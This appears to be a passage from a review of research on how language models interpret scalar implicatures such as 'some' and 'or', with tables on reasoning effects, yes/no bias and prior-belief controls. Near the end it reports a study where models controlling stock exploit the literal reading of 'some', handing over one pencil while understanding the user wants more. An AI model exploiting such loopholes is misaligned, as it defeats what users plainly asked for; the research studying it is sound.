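Kou and colleagues measure the reading a model chooses as R, the share of its yes/no answers that are pragmatic, averaged over items. The effect of reasoning is

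ΔR = R(full reasoning) − R(no reasoning)

With full reasoning, the model stops when it is ready, or after 8,192 tokens. For GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the comparison is between the highest and lowest effort. The table shows ΔR in percentage points:

| Model | "some" | "or" | Scales such as good/excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −37.2 | −61.6 | −7.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +5.5 |
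| Qwen3-14B | −21.8 | −13.1 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +4.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | +41.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | +20.8 |

Pragmatic readings fell significantly in 30 of 40 open models. The 30 include models such as Qwen3.5-2B, where the fall was significant for "or" but not for "some". The main tests used only 26 to 33 items per word, but larger sets of 300 confirmed most of the results. On the larger set for "some", Qwen3-8B's rate of pragmatic answers fell from 38.8% to 1.1%. The odd pairs with "all" or "none" in the first sentence can't fully explain this drop, because at 1.1% the model was also answering literally on the ordinary pairs.

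Longer reasoning did not make the models generally worse at understanding speakers. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 10.7 points on metaphors and by 17.5 on a set of indirect answers, where the model has to interpret a reply such as "I've been so bored at work" as a yes or a no. Qwen3 models from 8B up also gave the pragmatic reading slightly more often on scales like good/excellent, but the rates stayed low, rising from 4.9% to 10.4% in Qwen3-8B. Kou and colleagues had planned to correlate the models' rates with human rates scale by scale but did not run that test, so their results don't show whether reasoning brings models closer to human scalar diversity.

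### Forcing an answer partway through

A small amount of reasoning had the opposite effect. Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B after a fixed number of tokens and made it answer. For "some", the changes relative to no reasoning were:

| Reasoning | Change in pragmatic readings (points) |
|---|---|
| 128 tokens | +37.2 |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 |
| Full | −28.2 |

A second experiment cut the model's completed reasoning short at different points, added the marker that ends the reasoning, and recorded the answer. With no reasoning text, 35.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers for "some" were pragmatic. The rate rose to 52.0% with the first 128 tokens and fell to 1.1% with the full text. This early rise of 16.2 points is much smaller than the 37.2-point rise in the table. The two experiments used different items, and in the first, the model also read a sentence about limited time before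 it answered. Qwen3-32B showed the later fall but no early rise.

Kou and colleagues say that the models first "entertain" the pragmatic reading and then cancel it. In 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's texts for "some", the answer was pragmatic after at least one early cut and literal after the full text. But they tried up to eight cuts per text. Eight independent answers, each with a 13% chance of being pragmatic, would include at least one pragmatic answer 67% of the time, so the figure could arise without a stable early interpretation.

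Interrupting the model may also affect its answer. When Kou and colleagues cut off Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning within the first 32 to 64 tokens, the share of pragmatic answers for scales like good/excellent rose to 44.1%, although the model's probabilities at the answer position still favoured the literal answer. They therefore describe the method as an intervention on the text, not a reading of a hidden interpretation. In the examples they print, the reasoning starts by restating the question, so a useful control would replace the first 128 tokens with a neutral restatement of the same length.

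### A preference for "yes" or "no"

In the main test, a model that starts to prefer "no" will look more literal on every item, so Kou and colleagues also asked whether it was "still left open" that the second statement was true. The pragmatic answer to that question is "no".

The two questions can roughly separate a change in pragmatic readings from a change in the tendency to answer "yes". If longer reasoning changes the rate of pragmatic readings by p and the rate of "yes" answers by y, the measured change is p + y on the original question and p − y on the reversed one. So p is the average of the two changes, and y is half their difference.

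| Model | Original question | Reversed question | Shift in reading (p) | Shift towards "yes" (y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −37.7 | +22.7 | −7.5 | −30.2 |
| GPT-5 | −15.2 | −3.4 | −9.3 | −5.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +19.2 | −13.0 | +3.1 | +16.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +10.8 | +5.0 | +7.9 | +2.9 |

The separation is only approximate, since rates can't fall below zero and the two questions aren't exact opposites. Still, it suggests that most of the change in Qwen3-8B was a shift towards "no" and most of the change in Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a shift towards "yes". DeepSeek-V4 remains an unexplained exception. Its two versions became 8.9 and 16.9 points more pragmatic on "some", but Kou and colleagues report their results only for the original question.

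As a further check, Kou and colleagues used a format with three options and no "yes" or "no", in which Qwen3-8B's pragmatic readings of "some" fell by 34.0 points after reasoning. But this format asks whether the second sentence must be true if the first one is, and the correct answer is "not necessarily". A model that gives this answer more often after reasoning may therefore just be answering more accurately. The best evidence for a shift in interpretation comes from models that became more literal on both yes/no questions. On the reversed question, pragmatic readings of "some" fell by 31.7 points in Qwen3.5-9B and by 11.7 points in gpt-oss-20b.

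### The predictions that failed

Kou and colleagues fixed their predictions in advance and report which ones failed. The results from the 30 models count against the prediction that more reasoning produces more implicatures. The opposite prediction had only partial support, because one of its criteria combined all the scales in IMPPRES, and on that measure Qwen3-14B hardly changed (+0.5 points). A third account predicted that larger models would reverse the effect, but they did not.

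They had also expected the literal tendency to come from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but in OLMo-3 it appeared before any reinforcement learning. When the models answered without reasoning, the rate for "some" fell from 75.6% to 39.7% after training on examples of written reasoning. In another family, Tülu-3, it fell from 46.2% to 14.1% when the developers trained the model on preferences between answers.

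The wording of the reasoning did little to explain the change. Expressions such as "technically" came before the switch to a literal answer in only 20.6% of the Qwen3-8B texts that switched, and they appeared in 39.1% of the texts that did not switch.

Another prediction was that one sentence about what the speaker intends, placed at the start of the reasoning, would restore at least half of the lost implicatures. In Qwen3-8B it fell a little short, raising the rate for "some" from 0% to 12.8%, compared with 29.5% without reasoning. In Qwen3.5-9B it did more than predicted:

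| Qwen3.5-9B | Pragmatic readings of "some" (%) |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 39.7 |
| Full reasoning | 1.3 |
| Reasoning that starts with a neutral sentence | 11.5 |
| Reasoning that starts with a sentence about logic | 5.1 |
| Reasoning that starts with a sentence about the speaker's intention | 44.9 |

The sentence about intention may hint at the answer the experimenter wants, but such a hint helps only if the model can work out what the speaker would have intended. The 1.3% therefore doesn't show that Qwen3.5-9B lacks the implicature. GPT-4's "no" answers in Lin and colleagues' study may have had a similar cause.

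### Right answers without the utterance

A pragmatic answer can also mislead, because a model may answer "yes" without relying on the speaker's sentence. Kou and colleagues tested for a preference for "yes" by removing that sentence and asking the same question. GPT-5 then answered "yes" 26.9 points more often at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort. This may be because a statement like "Not all teenagers criticize Guy" is likely to be true whether or not anyone has said "some".

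Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, measured this effect directly. Their test set, ImplicatureX, includes 46 sentences with "some" from the telephone conversations that Degen had studied. In one, a speaker says that "some places" really nail people for tax. The model reads the interpretation "Some, but not all, places nail them for tax" and has to say whether it is true or false. An item counts as correct if "true" gets the higher probability. In the control, the model sees only the interpretation, and the question is about its prior knowledge. The results, in percent:

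| Model | With the utterance | Without the utterance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.8 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.7 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.1 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 82.6 | 95.7 |

People who read the utterances got all 46 right. Qwen 2.5 72B also got all 46 right, both with and without the utterance, so its score isn't evidence that it inferred anything from the word "some". A model can judge the interpretation plausible without the utterance because most things that are true of some places are not true of all of them.

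"True" is also the correct answer for every item, so a model that always gave it would score 100%. Always answering "True" can't fully explain Llama 3.3 70B's results, because without the utterances it accepted only 64% of the interpretations in another part of the test, which used less standard implicatures from telephone conversations.

This control measures how well the model could do without the information being tested, as a baseline of starting vectors or word frequency does for a probe. When the baseline is already at 100%, subtracting it from the model's score can't show what the utterance adds. The test needs items on which prior belief favours the opposite answer. Sentences like "Some elephants are mammals" come close, because everyone knows that all elephants are mammals. Most adults reject such sentences in the experiments that Kou and colleagues cite, but Qwen3-8B accepted them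 96.7% of the time when answering without reasoning.

Cancellation is another way to separate the effect of the utterance from that of prior belief. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues added a sentence such as "I think they all do that now" and checked whether the probability of the "not all" interpretation fell. Prior belief alone can't cause a fall, because it is the same with and without the added sentence. The probability fell on 76.1% of items for Llama 3.3 70B and 93.5% for GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

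But any extra sentence might lower the probability. When the researchers added a sentence that supported the interpretation, Llama's probability rose on only 8.7% of the items. The probability may already have been too high to rise much, or it may tend to fall whatever sentence is added. Comparing the fall after a cancellation with the fall after an unrelated sentence would distinguish these possibilities.

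Whether reasoning seems to help can depend on which items a test includes. When Kou and colleagues ran ImplicatureX on Qwen3-8B, full reasoning lowered the model's recognition of "some" implicatures from 100% to 65.2% but raised its recognition of cancellations from 46.4% to 94.2%.

### What a model does when asked for "some" pencils

Experimenters can also test what a model does instead of asking it about meaning. Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, told models that they controlled a robotic system and had a stock of objects, such as 100 pencils. The models had to keep as many as possible but also hand objects over on request. A user then said, "give me some of your pencils". Giving one pencil satisfies a very literal reading of "some", but the user almost certainly wants more.

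Llama-3.1-70B gave a single object in 318 of 480 trials (66%). It generally did so whether it had 10 objects or 10,000, and whether they were cheap or expensive. Gemini-2.0-Flash behaved similarly, while GPT-4o and the Qwen 2.5 models usually gave more than one.

Choi and colleagues also asked, in a separate question without the instruction to keep objects, whether the user wanted one object or more than one. Llama-3.1-70B, Gemini-2.0-Flash and nine of the other 12 models answered "more than one" every time. In a response printed in the paper, Llama wrote that "some" was ambiguous and chose one pencil as the smallest quantity that would satisfy the request. This written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. An experimenter who recorded only the number of pencils could have concluded that Llama did not understand the request.

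In this study, "more than one" was always the right answer to the question about the user's wishes, so the models may simply have favoured it. Matching requests for "one of your pencils" would have tested this. The study also contrasts one object with several, whereas the other experiments test the inference from "some" to "not all". A closer parallel would give the model a reason to hand over everything, such as expensive storage, and record whether it treats a request for "some" as permission to do so.

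### Whether competence should survive these changes

Someone who knows that "some" suggests "not all" should reach that conclusion whether the answer is "yes" or "no", and whether they think for a second or a minute. If a model's answers swing by 30 points when the experimenter changes such details, it may have no settled knowledge of the implicature. Cho reaches a similar conclusion because sentence probabilities and prompts give different results, and says the models' pragmatic reasoning is not "a stable competence". If every literal answer is excused as a strict reading of the question, no result could show that a model lacks the inference.

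The reply's standard is too strict if it requires the same answer every time. People's answers also depended on the task in Geurts and Pouscoulous's experiment, and Bott and Noveck's participants changed theirs under time pressure. Researchers can answer the charge of making excuses if they identify what prevented the pragmatic answer and then remove it. The sentence about the speaker's intention removed that obstacle for Qwen3.5-9B. If no such change restores the inference, ignorance becomes the better explanation.

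A more reasonable requirement is that a model's answers change with the things that affect an implicature, such as what the speaker knows, and stay the same when only the form of the question changes. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a speaker says "some" after checking either every object or only part of them. A panel of annotators judged 12 scenarios of each kind and found "some" misleading whenever the speaker had checked every object and acceptable whenever the speaker had not.

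Most models hardly distinguished the two situations. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B's rate of pragmatic readings differed between them by only 4.2 points. For models like this, the reply is largely right, because the speaker's knowledge should strongly affect their answers but barely does. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models, whose rates differed by 84.0 points at low effort and 62.5 at high effort. Its answers are the strongest evidence of the competence, even though longer reasoning made them less sensitive to what the speaker knew.
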